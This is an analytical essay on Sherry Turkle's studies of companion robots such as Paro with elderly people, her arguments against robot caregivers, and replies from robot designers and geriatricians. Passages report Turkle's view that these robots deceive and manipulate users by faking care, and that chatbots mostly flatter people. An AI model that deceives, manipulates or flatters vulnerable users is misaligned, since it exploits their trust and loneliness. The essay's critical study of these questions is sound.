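# Sherry Turkle on Paro and robot companions for the elderly

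## What did Turkle see when she gave robots to old people?

Sherry Turkle is an American sociologist and clinical psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how people relate to computers. Starting in the late 1990s, she and her research group took companion robots to old people in Massachusetts nursing homes and in their own houses. These robots are made to keep people company and evoke feeling, rather than to lift them or fetch medicine. The best known is Paro, a furry robot shaped like a baby harp seal. Many of the old people grew attached to the robots and told them stories and secrets. Turkle concluded that machines that only seem to care should not do the work of caring, and robot designers and others have been responding to her argument since.

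Turkle has a joint Harvard doctorate in sociology and personality psychology and is a licensed clinical psychologist, according to MIT's profile, *Sherry Turkle*. In her early books on computers, she found much to praise. But in a November 2006 lecture, which MIT News covered in *Robotic pets may be bad medicine for melancholy*, she said, "I have finally met technology that upsets and concerns me." In her latest book, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), she extends that worry to chatbots.

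Turkle and her assistants brought a robot to someone, watched what happened and asked about it, and in some cases they kept coming back for a year. Her clinical training shows in how she listens for the person a robot stands in for in someone's life, and in how she writes up her findings as case histories, with very little counting.

### The robots and the idea behind the study

Takanori Shibata, a Japanese engineer, designed Paro. In *Diary*, an essay for the London Review of Books, Turkle (2006) writes that it can tell a gentle stroke from a rough one and that it turns towards voices, which looks like eye contact. How people treat it changes its internal "states of mind", and with them its behaviour. Turkle's fullest account of the fieldwork is chapter 6 of her 2011 book, *Alone Together*, which opens at a 2009 meeting at MIT where Shibata was presenting Paro to the American market at a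 price of about $6,000. He told the audience that it understood some 500 English words, that it was not a toy, and that it was robust enough for a nursing home. Turkle had three broken Paros in her basement, but she had come only to observe and kept quiet.

The group also used two cheaper robots, Hasbro's doll My Real Baby and Sony's dog AIBO. According to ASME's *The Robotic Moment*, the doll cries for bottles, burping and caresses, and fusses when it gets too little attention or too much stimulation. AIBO learns tricks if its owner trains it. One woman Turkle quotes in the 2006 essay thought AIBO was better than a real dog because it would not betray her or suddenly die. Nursing-home residents similarly remarked that the robots they met do not die and can be fixed.

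Turkle's term for all of these is relational artifact. In *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (2007) she defines it as "a computational object explicitly designed to engage a user in a relationship". She thinks such objects work by pushing "Darwinian buttons", her name for cues that people evolved to take as signs of another creature's interest. The robot meets a person's eyes or follows her movement across the room, then displays a need, such as hunger. People who tend to the need become attached and start to want the machine to care about them in return. The robot does not have to be clever for this to happen. Tamagotchis, the egg-shaped toys of 1997 with a virtual creature on a tiny screen, had the same effect using beeps.

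Turkle distinguishes these robots from old-fashioned dolls, which also get plenty of affection, by contrasting projection with engagement. A child projects onto a rag doll, imagining its wishes because it does nothing itself, much as a patient imagines pictures in a Rorschach inkblot. When a doll sobs or says it wants a hug, the child has something to respond to, so she engages with it and treats it as someone with feelings. In the 1970s Turkle thought ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning typed remarks back into questions, was harmless because she saw it as a kind of Rorschach test. The robots made her wonder whether she had underestimated it.

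Projection and engagement are less distinct than they sound. In the same 2007 paper, Turkle writes that people with robots act out both halves of the relationship, "projecting the robot's side as well as their own", which looks like projection as she uses the word. Engagement may be better understood as projection onto something that keeps supplying new cues.

### When, where and how many

Turkle says she began field research with these machines in 1997, and by the spring of 2009 she had been studying Paro in Massachusetts nursing homes for several years. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), the Mitchell Kapor Foundation and Intel paid for the research. The number of old people involved is less clear. In Psychotherapy Networker's *The Empathy Gap*, she says she interviewed hundreds of people across generations in the 1990s and early 2000s, but that figure covers all her studies of artificial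 intelligence.

NSF's *The Implications of Making Care-giving Robots Lifelike* describes an earlier study of how 40 elderly people interacted with AIBO, My Real Baby and Furby, an owl-like toy that appears to learn English. They responded in three broad ways. Some explored the robot with interest but treated it as an object. Some reacted strongly and recoiled at the same time, handling the robot as if it were alive while refusing to accept that they had any feelings about it. Others treated it as a conscious being and invested a lot of emotion in it. NSF doesn't report how many people fell into each group. Those figures would help a reader judge how typical the people in the book are.

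### The cases

The story Turkle has told most often is about a 72-year-old woman, called Miriam in the book, who lived in a nursing home outside Boston and whose son had broken off contact with her. In a session Turkle was recording, Miriam stroked Paro and said, "Yes, you're sad, aren't you. It's tough out there." Then she petted it again, trying to comfort it and, in Turkle's reading, comforting herself. The nurses and attendants were happy for her to confide in the robot. When Turkle described the scene, people usually thought of pets. She replied that she did not know what a dog or cat might sense from an old woman in that state, but she did know that Paro understood nothing.

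Turkle writes that the woman came to believe the robot was depressed. The evidence is what the woman said to the robot, but people say such things to teddy bears without believing them, so the evidence for the belief is weaker than the evidence for the comfort.

Andy's case runs over a year and is much more detailed. He was 76, a retired insurance agent whose children no longer visited. He had so little company that he made Turkle and her two assistants promise, every time, to come back soon. Most of all he wanted to talk about Edith, his ex-wife. When he got a My Real Baby, he first treated it as a mascot, sitting it on the windowsill in his favourite baseball cap and showing it to visitors. Within a few weeks he was holding it like a child, giving it its bottle and calling it Minnie. After three months he renamed it Edith. He told it things he wished he had said during the marriage and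 worked through ways he and his ex-wife might be reunited, perhaps after his death. He thought the doll's face looked like hers. He also told the researchers that he knew it was a toy and that people might think he was crazy.

Andy was clearly projecting when he saw his former wife in the face of a mass-produced baby doll. But he was also responding to the machine's behaviour, which he could not have done with a rag doll. Once he pulled a funny face and the doll happened to laugh at exactly the right moment, which delighted him.

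Down the hall lived Jonathan, 74, a former computer technician known for being curt. He brought a Phillips screwdriver to his first session alone with My Real Baby. With permission, he took the doll apart as far as he could, until he reached a chip whose workings he could not get at. At first he talked mainly about its programming, but a few months later he had stopped mentioning programs and was talking about its emotions. He said he would never talk to a "regular doll", and he always called this one a robot or a computer. He kept it in his closet so that he could talk to it in private, and he said that talking to it made him less anxious because it would not criticise or ridicule him. Turkle writes that after a year the doll was both men's closest companion.

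Of the two, Jonathan better shows that people don't have to be confused to fall for these machines. He knew what he was dealing with, but that didn't keep him detached for long. Turkle's group had seen something similar in children. In a 2001 study, they showed 30 children the inner workings of Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT, while its main developer explained for half an hour how it tracked eyes and imitated movement. Within minutes of the explanation, the children were competing for Cog's attention again.

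The disturbing case is Edna, who was 82 and lived alone in the house where she had raised her family. Her granddaughter Gail was visiting with two-year-old Amy, and for about half an hour after the researchers arrived, Edna hugged Amy, fed her snacks and gave her a late birthday present. Then the team handed Edna a My Real Baby. For most of the next hour she fed it, rocked it and told it about its nap, while Amy brought her a cookie, then a Kleenex, and got no response. At one point Edna told Amy to lower her voice because the baby was sleeping. Gail was shocked, and the researchers coughed nervously.

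When they asked Edna whether she would like to have the doll at home, she was annoyed. She said, "No. Why would I?" and told them dolls were for children. She admitted that talking to it had felt no different from talking to a real baby, and called that frightening. At the end she handed it back, said she felt no connection to it, and went back to being a hostess. She fits NSF's description of people who are both drawn in and repelled.

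Turkle later writes that it "seems clear" that Edna would prefer to confide in a robot. That goes well beyond what happened, since Edna had the doll for part of one day and turned down the offer of more. Visitors from MIT had also brought her a novel machine and sat watching her, and a conscientious host might well feel that she ought to give it her attention. Edna worried aloud about doing things "right". The afternoon does show that a simple robot can draw someone's attention away from a child who is asking for it, at least for an hour. Turkle plausibly explains this by saying that Edna could no longer keep up with Amy's changing tastes in toys and snacks, but could meet every demand the doll made.

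Adele, 78, hesitantly gave Turkle the most interesting criticism of Paro in the chapter. The robot reminded her of a great-aunt who used to shut herself in her room and talk to a family photograph. Adele thought Paro encouraged the same sort of talk, but added, "Maybe it's better to talk to a photograph." She would know she was among her memories with a photograph, but was less sure with a robot. Turkle connects this with Edna, whose robot doll prompted a memory and then interrupted it. Edna had just remembered one of her own children's words for a blanket when the doll's next cry brought her back to an imaginary feeding.

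Tim, 53, had a mother in the same nursing home as Miriam. He visited several times a week, and every visit was painful, because he used to leave her staring at a wall in a big room that still smelled of smoke. Now she had Paro in her lap and talked to it. "It makes it easier to walk out that door," he said. Turkle worries about where that ease might lead, though she does not report that Tim came less often.

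### The residents who preferred the assistants

Residents grew so attached to the dolls that when it was time to collect them, they became evasive and said the dolls were lost. Turkle mostly gave up and bought new ones. But in the same chapter, she reports that over years of study, when residents could choose between spending time with a robot and talking to a researcher, most gratefully chose the researcher. Retellings of the famous cases tend to leave this out.

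Turkle goes further and says it often seemed that people came to the sessions only for the chance to spend time with her assistants. One young man was a far greater attraction than the Paro he was trying to introduce, and some of the women told him so in bawdy terms. The home's management then decided that the study could not continue. Turkle's account of the reason is a little unclear. She first says that the home was very short of resources, and later that the visitors left because residents had not paid enough attention to the robot. She calls it a depressing time.

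Andy clung to his robot doll, but he also begged the researchers to return, and Turkle believes he would rather have talked to a person. The robot stood in for company he lacked. Jonathan is the only one of the six who said outright that he preferred a machine for some purposes.

It is also unclear what exactly the residents were responding to. The robots came with friendly young people from MIT, who asked questions and listened to the answers. The homes made time with the robots part of their programme, and Turkle notes that the doll's demands seemed genuine partly because the staff appeared to take them seriously. In a place where little happens, the robot was also a novelty that people passed around and argued about. Any of these could have lifted someone's mood even if the robot had no sensors.

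### How much weight the cases can bear

The case studies had no comparison groups, such as residents given a plain stuffed seal or a visitor without a seal, which would have helped to separate these influences. Turkle did take part in a separate group experiment with Paro switched on and off. Selection is another problem, because she chose the handful of people in the book from the large number she met over many years. She says that many residents became attached to Paro and that some lost interest, but she doesn't give numbers for either group.

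In the review *Alone Together 1*, Slee (2012), who generally considers storytelling in non-fiction a slippery tactic, admired the robot half of Turkle's book and thought the stories were one reason it worked. Stories do seem to be good evidence for some kinds of claims. One well-observed case is enough to show that a competent adult can know a doll is a machine and still confide in it for a year. But hand-picked cases, however many there are, can't show how common this is, or whether such people end up better or worse off than they would have been without the doll.

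The details also change between versions. The woman with Paro has no name in the 2006 essay, is Ruth in the 2007 paper and appears to be Miriam in the book. Andy is 74 and his ex-wife is Rose in the two earlier versions; in the book he is 76 and she is Edith. These differences should not count against Turkle. Researchers who publish intimate case histories routinely change names and personal details so that nobody can recognise the participants, which would explain the differences.

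Other differences are harder to explain as disguise. In the 2006 essay the woman's son has cut her off, but in the 2012 TED talk, *Connected, but alone?*, she is "a woman who had lost a child", according to the transcript at digitalcast.jp. Turkle may have been disguising her further, or may have meant the estrangement, since a mother can be said to lose a living son. Listeners are unlikely to have understood it that way. In *Rethinking the Design of Robotic Pets for Older Adults*, Lazar, Thompson and colleagues describe her as a woman whose child had died. A bereaved mother talking to a robot seal is more harrowing than an estranged one, and the talk has had some eight million views.

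The accounts also differ on the number of dolls. In the book, Turkle leaves four My Real Babies in a nursing home over a summer and finds seven in the autumn, because the staff had bought three more on eBay. According to MIT News's report of her 2006 lecture, she left "a few" and discovered that the staff had bought 25. The reporter may have misheard, or she may have been speaking of another home. Buying 25 would suggest that the staff were using the dolls almost as a matter of policy, rather than just adding to a popular activity.

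The difference that matters most for her argument concerns Jonathan. In the 2006 and 2007 versions, he would rather talk to a robot about his problems than to a person. The book quotes him at more length, and there he says he would take very private matters to a computer for fear of ridicule, but would enjoy talking to a person more about anything less private.

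## Why does Turkle think robots should not be caregivers?

Turkle does not deny that the robots comforted people. In the 2006 essay, she wrote that decisions about robots for old people cannot depend only on whether old people like them. In the 2007 paper on authenticity, she asked whether attachments to robots might make people feel better and still be "bad for us as moral beings".

Turkle makes at least five arguments, though she has never set them out as a list. They concern care, deceit, grief, family guilt and what people come to expect of each other, and they vary a lot in strength. Some are predictions that could prove false, while others would still apply if every resident with a Paro became happier.

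### Caring for and caring about

In autumn 2005, Turkle went to a symposium called "Caring Machines: Artificial Intelligence in Eldercare". As she tells it in *Alone Together*, she asked the participants, who included AI scientists, nurses, philosophers and nursing home owners, whether the title assumed that machines can be made to care. Some assured her they meant only that machines would take care of people, not that machines would care about them. A physician gave examples: a machine that cuts your toenails, bathes you, or talks with you if you are lonely. "Same thing," the physician said. Others thought she was quibbling over semantics.

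The physician's list shows why Turkle wouldn't drop the point. Cutting someone's toenails has the same result whoever does it, but a lonely person talks in large part because she wants somebody to take an interest in her. Turkle says that when Miriam confided in Paro, the robot took care of her wish to tell her story but did not care about her or the story.

This seems right, but it establishes less than Turkle wants. A robot's company lacks something, but a resident who gets it from her friends may not be harmed by having the robot too. Human attendants don't always provide it either. Turkle acknowledges this, writing that people accept the idea of a robot nurse more easily where human nursing is already scripted and machinelike. She takes this as a sign that the human work has fallen below a standard people can meet, but the director of an understaffed home could agree with her and still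 buy the robot.

Turkle does not object to assistive robots that do practical jobs such as delivering medicine, reaching high shelves or detecting that someone is lying on the floor. In *Robot Companions*, Turkle (2014) called a machine for this kind of help "an excellent idea" and a machine for conversation about human relationships a bad one. Some old people told her they would rather have a robot bathe them because it would intrude less on their privacy, which she reports without arguing. One nursing home director hoped that robots would be "neutral", since nurses sometimes talk down to residents or call them "sweetie".

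An accident made Turkle less sure that robots should do even the practical jobs. At a robotics conference in autumn 2004, colleagues told her about Nursebot, which reminds old people to eat and take their medicine, and can accompany patients to appointments around a hospital. One called it "a robot even Sherry can love". A few months later she fell on icy steps in Harvard Square and fractured a bone, and hospital orderlies wheeled her from test to test. They knew how much it hurt when they lifted her onto the radiology table, and they were funny. The orderly who took her to be discharged gave her a high five because the bone would heal completely. Nursebot might have managed the logistics, she writes, but "when it comes to care, there may be no pedestrian jobs."

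This is a bigger problem for her position than she acknowledges. If an orderly can show that he cares about someone while pushing a stretcher, a nurse can do the same while bringing pills or running a bath, so sorting robots by task won't work. It might be better to ask what human contact a particular machine would remove. A medicine dispenser may remove none in the house of someone who lives alone, but in a hospital it might remove the only chat a patient has that morning.

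### Who is deceived?

In the 2006 essay, Turkle called the exchange between person and robot "fundamentally deceitful" because it depends on the robot's ability to persuade us that it knows and cares that we exist. But several of her subjects said they did not believe this. Andy said he knew his doll was a toy, Edna called hers "only a mechanical thing", and Jonathan had taken his apart.

Turkle used to accept this kind of answer about ELIZA, whose users, she thought, were only talking to it "as if" it were a person. She writes that with the newer robots, people seem to experience very little in that spirit. Yet Edna sounds a lot like someone in an "as if" frame of mind, like people who cry at films without believing that the characters exist. When the researchers asked whether the doll could have feelings, she said she didn't know how to answer because it was an inanimate object. A moment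 later she was stroking its face and asking it why it was crying.

The argument that robots give people false beliefs therefore applies to fewer people than Turkle implies. It best fits people with dementia who may really take the seal for an animal. A broader version of the argument is that a machine can make someone feel heard even though she would say, if asked, that nobody was listening. This complaint is closer to one about manipulation than one about lying, because the designers have built in cues that people respond to regardless of what they believe.

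There is good evidence that knowing how a machine works doesn't stop people from responding to it emotionally. *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, Gleick's review of Turkle's new book, retells a story about Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA. His secretary knew how the program worked but still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

Turkle has had a similar experience. Her mother, Harriet, died of cancer in 1968 after hiding the illness from her. *How Computers Reprogrammed Our Inner Lives* (So, 2026) describes how a research associate fed Turkle's memoir into ChatGPT and told it to play Harriet. The replies sounded sentimental and clichéd to Turkle, and she knew that nobody was there. She still couldn't look away from the screen, and she asked the chatbot why it had left her father.

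At least one robot maker has taken the problem seriously. *Building a Companion* (Berlinger et al., 2026) examines documents by and for the team developing ElliQ, a companion robot for old people who live alone. The team's principles include presenting the robot authentically and preventing users from depending on it too much. Honest presentation would help people who are confused about what they are talking to, but it would do little for Jonathan, who always knew he was talking to a robot.

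### Pets, and people who pretend

People often point out to Turkle that a cat doesn't understand its owner's troubles either. She replies that pets have bodies, feel pain and know hunger, so their owners have something in common with them. Owners also know what they are choosing. A 45-year-old woman with three cats told Turkle that nothing helped her think like talking to them, but Turkle notes that people mostly don't wait for a pet's response to validate their ideas. Nobody advertises cats as future people, either. Andy's and Jonathan's robots, by contrast, became useful "just at the point when they became substitute humans".

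This answer is good for a doll named after someone's ex-wife but much weaker for Paro, which looks like a baby seal and doesn't talk. A resident with Paro in her lap is behaving much as she would with a cat. One of Turkle's graduate students, watching the recording of Edna ignoring her great-granddaughter, said that people would have been amused if the distraction had been a beautiful cat, and that "really, it's the same thing". The remaining difference is that a cat is alive and can be comfortable or frightened. That may well matter, but it has nothing to do with the owner mistaking the cat for a person.

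Another common reply is that people also pretend to care. Turkle quotes a question from a New York Times article on Paro and similar machines: who has not "feigned interest in another"? Colleagues at the 2004 conference went further and told her that all social relationships depend on performance, so robots would simply be new performers. Turkle answers that "a robot cannot pretend because it can only pretend", since people can pretend to care but a robot cannot care.

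She is using the word in two senses, so this is not the contradiction it seems to be. A bored nurse who feigns interest could still take a real interest tomorrow, which a robot cannot do. Turkle had made the point more plainly in 2007, when she wrote that in being disappointed by people, "at least we are disappointed about genuine potential".

In the same paper, Turkle describes Richard, a former colleague whom a car accident had left severely disabled. He told her that staff at a rehabilitation centre had hurt him on purpose. One pulled him by the hair and another dragged him by his tubes. He said a robot would never do that, but the person who had dragged him "had a story", and he could find out about it. Turkle reports that he preferred the sadist to the robot as long as his life was not in danger.

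Richard's view deserves respect, and it shows that Turkle's point about human potential is more than an abstract distinction. But it is one man's preference, and someone else in his position might reasonably choose a robot that doesn't pull hair. Turkle can't consistently treat his preference as a warning while holding that other people's liking for robots settles nothing.

### The widow and her two sons

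In *Alone Together*, Turkle tells of two brothers who disagreed about buying a Paro for their 94-year-old mother. Her husband of seventy years had died five months earlier, and most of her friends were dead. The elder brother thought the robot was worth the money because she was depressed. The younger found the idea offensive. He said she had a right to be sad and needed to be around people who had also lost "mothers and husbands and children". Turkle sides with him, arguing that the mother was saying goodbye and that this was no time to cheer her up with "robot games".

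Turkle thinks robots should not be caregivers because they have no life experience to draw on. In *There Will Never Be an Age of Artificial Intimacy*, a New York Times essay, Turkle (2018) wrote that machines "have not known the arc of a human life" and feel nothing about the losses people describe to them. Old people are often trying to make sense of their lives, so she finds it perverse to offer them listeners that don't understand what a life is.

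The brothers disagree partly about whether their mother is depressed or only grieving. Deep sadness five months after such a death is normal, but depression is an illness, and treating it might leave her better able to grieve. Turkle doesn't report what the mother wanted. It is also unclear why she couldn't have had both the robot and the company of other widows. Elsewhere in the chapter, Turkle comes close to accepting such a combination. She explains that in the psychoanalytic tradition, patients get better through a relationship with a therapist who pushes back, and that merely telling secrets isn't enough. She calls Andy's and Jonathan's robots "one-half of a good idea" and says that having a person work with them might make it whole.

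The argument, taken strictly, also rules out too much. A photograph has no life cycle, yet Adele thought it might be a better thing to talk to than Paro. Diaries have helped many people through bereavement, because the benefit comes from the writer's own effort. But some consolation depends on who offers it. "I lost my husband too" comforts a widow only if it is true, and no machine can truthfully say it.

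### Guilt and visits

Tim was grateful that Paro made it easier to walk away from his mother at the end of a visit, and Turkle asks whether robots will "cure conscience". In spring 2009 she put the case of robots in elder care to a class of Harvard undergraduates taught by Michael Sandel, a political theorist. Sandel asked them to picture an old woman in a home who took comfort from Paro, and to look at it as her sons and daughters would. They might feel that they owed her less now that a robot "had it covered". He was surprised at how easily the students accepted the robot. They kept returning to three propositions: the child has to leave, it is better to leave one's mother content, and children should do whatever it takes to make her happy. Turkle left the class "sobered". (Sandel has since endorsed her new book, according to Turkle's website.)

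The students took for granted that the child must leave and that only the mother's contentment counts, and those assumptions guaranteed their conclusion that the robot is a good thing. They did not address whether the child must leave so soon, or whether a family that feels better will stop looking for a better home.

Turkle predicts that relatives who feel less guilty will visit less, though they might visit more, since people also avoid visits because they are painful. She also makes a moral claim, that guilt can be warranted. If a mother spends her days staring at a wall, her son is right to be troubled, and a robot that soothes them both may leave her situation much the same, even if he visits just as often. This argument assumes that he could do something about her situation, and many relatives can't do much.

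### Getting used to less

Turkle also thinks that people who practise sharing feelings with robots will get used to the narrow emotional range of machines and then ask less of everyone. She has noticed that people discussing robot caregivers begin by saying that a robot is better than nothing, because nobody is available for the job. Then they remember that attendants can be abusive and that nurses make mistakes, and soon they are calling the robot "better than anything".

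Turkle finds that people are most comfortable giving robots to patients with Alzheimer's disease or other dementias. She suggests that because these patients may have lost the ability to put themselves in another person's place, a companion that also lacks this ability seems appropriate. But dementia is often frightening, and those who have it may need the most human attention. She also asks "who is next on the list?" Researchers were already proposing companion robots for hospital patients and autistic people, and she wonders whether only the rich and "well adjusted" would get human company.

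The point about dementia holds up without a slippery-slope argument, because frightened people need reassurance regardless of who is given robots next. The general prediction is weaker. Most of Turkle's nursing-home residents chose the researchers over the robots when they could, so they are poor evidence for it. These residents had also spent seventy or eighty years learning what to expect from people. Jonathan comes closest to what she fears, but he already distrusted people, so the robot may have suited his outlook rather than caused it.

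In the 2018 essay, Turkle says that the forgetting starts before any robot arrives, when we first think of putting one in place. This makes her claim harder to test because, if she is right, comparing people with and without robots could miss the effect entirely. More recently, though, in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are* (Hayes, 2026), an interview about chatbots, she says that children are most at risk, and that people begin to find fault with friends and family for not being as endlessly supportive as the machine.

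### What evidence could settle

If researchers followed residents with a Paro for several years and found that they were happier, that their families visited as often as before and that their friendships were unharmed, Turkle would have to give up her prediction about visits and most of what she says about expectations, at least for old people. She could still say that the robot does not care about the resident, and that a grieving woman deserves company that knows what loss is. Evidence that residents are content would not refute these claims, because they are about what people owe the old.

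Researchers can partly test the charge of deceit by finding out what residents believe about the robot. But whether it is wrong to comfort people by triggering responses they can't help is a moral question.

### Does it matter how good the machines get?

In both the 2007 paper and the 2011 book, Turkle says that the answers depend on "what kind of people we are becoming", not on what robots or computers can do, now or later. She was writing about very simple machines, and this was how she rejected the usual promise that the next model would fix the problem. A Paro with better sensors would still have had no childhood and would not fear death.

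But in the same 2007 paper, Turkle writes that it "belongs to the future" to determine whether robots could ever deserve the feelings people have for them, and that in thinking about love we need to know what the robots are feeling. So it would matter to her if robots had real feelings, but not if they only got better at performing them.

Machines have become much better at performing empathy. In *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, Turkle describes demonstrating ChatGPT's new voice at her college reunion in June 2024. Seventy-one of her classmates had died in the previous five years. When she told the program that the reunion was emotionally difficult, it answered so sympathetically that she was taken aback, although she had been practising with it for days. She spent the rest of the talk arguing that chatbots cannot know or hear us, but afterwards her classmates asked her to help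 them install it.

Turkle builds *Artificial Intimacy* around stages of life, which the Financial Times lists as childhood, adolescence, love, work and death, with no separate stage for old age. In *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?* (Laine Perfas, 2026), an interview about the book, she names Paro with Tamagotchis, Furbies and AIBO as the earlier objects that showed her how readily people love what they nurture. In 2011 she was writing about old people who told a robot about their losses. Now the bereaved can talk to an imitation of the person they have lost, as she did with "Harriet", and she warns that machines are teaching people to deny grief.

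Fluent chatbots weaken one of her arguments and strengthen two others. Her complaint that a robot cannot push back was about the limits of My Real Baby, and a chatbot can disagree with a widow or ask about her husband by name. Turkle says that chatbots mostly flatter people instead, but a company could change that. Her worry about deceit is stronger for chatbots because, unlike a robot seal, they make claims about themselves by talking in the first person, which she calls "the original sin of chatbots". Her prediction about expectations also becomes more plausible, since a machine that converses well is a more tempting substitute for a friend.

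Turkle's argument about care assumes that the machine does not care about anyone. She hardly had to defend that premise in 2006, when everyone could agree that Paro understood nothing. She now tells Laine Perfas that there is "no 'I' there" in a chatbot. Gleick agrees with her, but he opens his review with the evolutionary theorist Richard Dawkins, who talked for hours with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and told it that it was conscious. Dawkins may well be wrong, and a fluent answer is weak evidence of feeling in a system trained on human writing. But anyone who shares his view will not accept Turkle's premise just because she asserts it.

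## How do robot designers and other advocates answer her?

Most people who defend companion robots accept that Paro feels nothing, but they disagree with Turkle's choice to compare it with a person who listens. They compare it with a sedative or with being left alone, and Paro looks much better by that comparison.

### Paro as a treatment

When Shibata came to MIT's AgeLab in 2009, Denmark had just ordered a thousand of his seals for its care homes. He showed videos of agitated old people calming down as they held one. In Turkle's account, the engineers, physicians and administrators in the room discussed how to get Paro past the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Only one person, who said she was a nurse, objected. She said that she and her colleagues had worked hard to stop representing the old as children, and that Paro seemed "a new and fancier teddy bear". Nobody answered her, and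 the discussion moved on to Paro's price.

The FDA classified Paro as a Class II medical device that same year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Grandma's new friend is wired* (2011). Class II covers moderate-risk devices, including powered wheelchairs, so the classification doesn't show that Paro cures loneliness.

AIST, Shibata's research institute in Japan, traces Paro to work that began in 1993 and aimed to replace therapy animals in hospitals and care homes. Shibata and Coughlin (2014) describe Paro as a drug-free therapy with "no negative side effects". In an interview with the lifestyle site Hive Life, Shibata compared Paro with the psychotropic drugs that staff commonly give to agitated people with dementia. He said the drugs take 30 to 45 minutes to work and can cause drowsiness and falls, so a caregiver has to stay with the patient anyway.

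This is a strong reply because nobody expects a sedative to care. Turkle's chapter on Paro doesn't discuss drugs. She does say that people with dementia may need human attention more than anyone, which is true but doesn't much help a night nurse with many other patients. If the seal spares someone a drug and a fall, only a very serious harm would outweigh that.

The claim of "no negative side effects" is still too strong. Turkle predicts that relatives will visit less and that families will stop looking for better care, and a trial that measured only the patient's agitation would not detect either effect.

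In Tampere University's *Emotional wellbeing sealed with deception*, Tuuli Turja makes another point that favours Shibata's side when she calls Paro more a receiver of care than a giver. Turkle concludes that robots should not do the work of caring, but a woman with Paro in her lap is doing that work herself. Turkle, too, had noticed that the robots' demands made residents feel wanted, and she remarks that old people have few things left that they can reliably look after. "Caregiver" is therefore a poor word for Paro, and the part of Turkle's objection that remains is that the seal's needs are fake.

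### Robots as a way to meet people

Cynthia Breazeal, a roboticist at MIT's Media Lab, founded the company that made Jibo, a tabletop robot with a touchscreen face that turns towards its users. She and Turkle have discussed such machines. According to VideoLectures' *Sociable Robots* (2011), Breazeal said the robots "open up a new world of questions", while Turkle was uneasy about what they do to the idea of human relationships.

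Breazeal's best argument is that a robot can bring people together. In *Designing Social Robots for Older Adults*, Breazeal, Ostrowski and colleagues (2019) call robots "social catalysts" and describe putting a Jibo in each common area of an assisted living home for three weeks. By the end, significantly more residents were gathering in those areas. People came for the robot and ended up talking to one another or teaching one another how to wake it up. In another study, older people who had a Jibo at home for a month took it to birthday parties and family gatherings.

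Turkle can hardly deny that this happens. Breazeal's group cites a 2006 paper that Turkle co-wrote, whose title begins "A sociable robot to encourage social interaction". In Turkle's book, Andy's doll starts out as an ice breaker. She worries about the next stage. Within weeks Andy was talking to the doll itself, and three weeks in a lounge may be too short to see that happen. Novelty could also explain much of the result, since residents might have gathered around a new aquarium too.

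Breazeal and colleagues quote one older person who told Jibo that assisted living is "pretty lousy", complained of having less independence than a 15-year-old grandson, and advised the robot to stay young. They offer this as evidence that people open up to social robots. Turkle could use the same speech as evidence for her side, because the person is explaining old age to a machine that will never grow old. The advice is also funny, and the speaker may have known how odd it was to give it to a robot.

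The catalyst argument works best for robots in shared rooms. It gives much less support to leaving a robot with someone who spends the day alone, the kind of person advocates usually have in mind when they talk about loneliness.

### Kidd's diet coach

Cory Kidd, another author of the 2006 paper, designed a robot diet coach about two feet high, with smiling eyes. According to Turkle, he left it in dieters' homes for six weeks. The dieters gave it daily information about food and exercise, and it encouraged them when they slipped up.

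Rose, a middle-aged woman, and her husband had put a hat on the robot before Kidd finished his first visit. She named it Maya and talked to it every day. When the six weeks were nearly up, she began avoiding Kidd's emails and managed to keep the robot for two more weeks. On the last day, she followed him to his car to check that he had strapped it in safely.

Gordon, a professor in his mid-fifties, put his robot on a table wedged between the sofa and the wall, where he could use it only by kneeling on the sofa or sitting backwards. At the end of the study, he scolded Kidd for a questionnaire that asked whether the system was "sincere". Kidd then asked whether the robot had a name. Gordon called it Ingrid, and he had moved it to his downstairs bedroom so that they could talk in private.

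Kidd put these stories in a separate chapter of his dissertation and said that they held no experimental lessons or hypotheses. Turkle thought they fit a consistent pattern in which somebody sends in a robot to do a job and "once it's there, people attach".

Kidd is right that a few stories can't show how often this happens. But he is too strict about hypotheses, since many come from stories like Gordon's. His own measurements support part of what Turkle says. Breazeal and colleagues report that people rated the physical robot higher for trust and emotional bond than a computer version of the coach, and stayed engaged with it longer. The attachment was probably part of how the coach worked.

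Whether it did any harm is a separate question, and Rose is a poor example of harm. Her husband had helped her dress the robot, and Turkle herself says that Rose had human company and a sunny personality. Gordon's case is hard to fit with the distinction Turkle draws between practical help and conversation, because he accepted a machine for practical help and it ended up in his bedroom.

### The shortage of carers

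In July 2014 Louise Aronson, a geriatrician at the University of California, San Francisco, defended robot caregivers in the New York Times. Salon's *How to annihilate the New York Times' call for "robot caregivers"* (2014) reports her argument that a dependable robot might be better than an unreliable or abusive carer, or no carer at all. Turkle replied in a letter to the paper. MercatorNet's *People seem to be turning against the i[can’t]Carebots* reprints part of it, in which she calls robots "inappropriate as caregivers for the elderly or for children". She says they "fool us into thinking they care about us" by keeping eye contact and remembering our names.

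Aronson (2014) recalls in *10 potential benefits of robot caregivers* that she began on Turkle's side. She first reacted to the subject by patting a colleague clumsily on the back and telling her, in a halting robot voice, not to cry. She reconsidered after reading about the machines and thinking about her housebound patients.

Most of the ten benefits Aronson lists are practical, such as lifting people, reminding them to take their pills and helping them use the toilet without a stranger or a relative in the room. Turkle accepts machines for much of this. She and Aronson disagree about whether robots should provide companionship. Aronson points out that a person with dementia may ask the same question forty times, and a robot won't lose patience. The patient in her article already had caregivers, friends and family, and "it wasn't enough". Aronson concludes that reducing loneliness "must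 take priority over our existential discomforts".

Some of the old people Turkle studied shared the discomfort that the last phrase attributes to onlookers. Edna found her doll frightening, and Adele suspected that a photograph would be better to talk to than Paro.

Turkle's main answer to the argument from scarcity is to call the scarcity "a social choice". She writes in *Alone Together* that most American meetings on robots and the old begin with the example of Japan, which foresaw a shortage of young workers and decided to build robots rather than bring in foreigners as caregivers. Speakers then say that America faces the same future. Some fifth-graders she interviewed asked instead, "Don't we have people for these jobs?" She thinks this is the right question, because a society decides how much time and money to give its old people.

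The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the point more concretely in her reply to Aronson, which MercatorNet also quotes. She argued that plenty of people are unemployed or underemployed, and many find care work fulfilling, but society doesn't want to pay them well. She blamed Japan's shortage on its hostility to immigration and on how little it does to help women combine children with a career.

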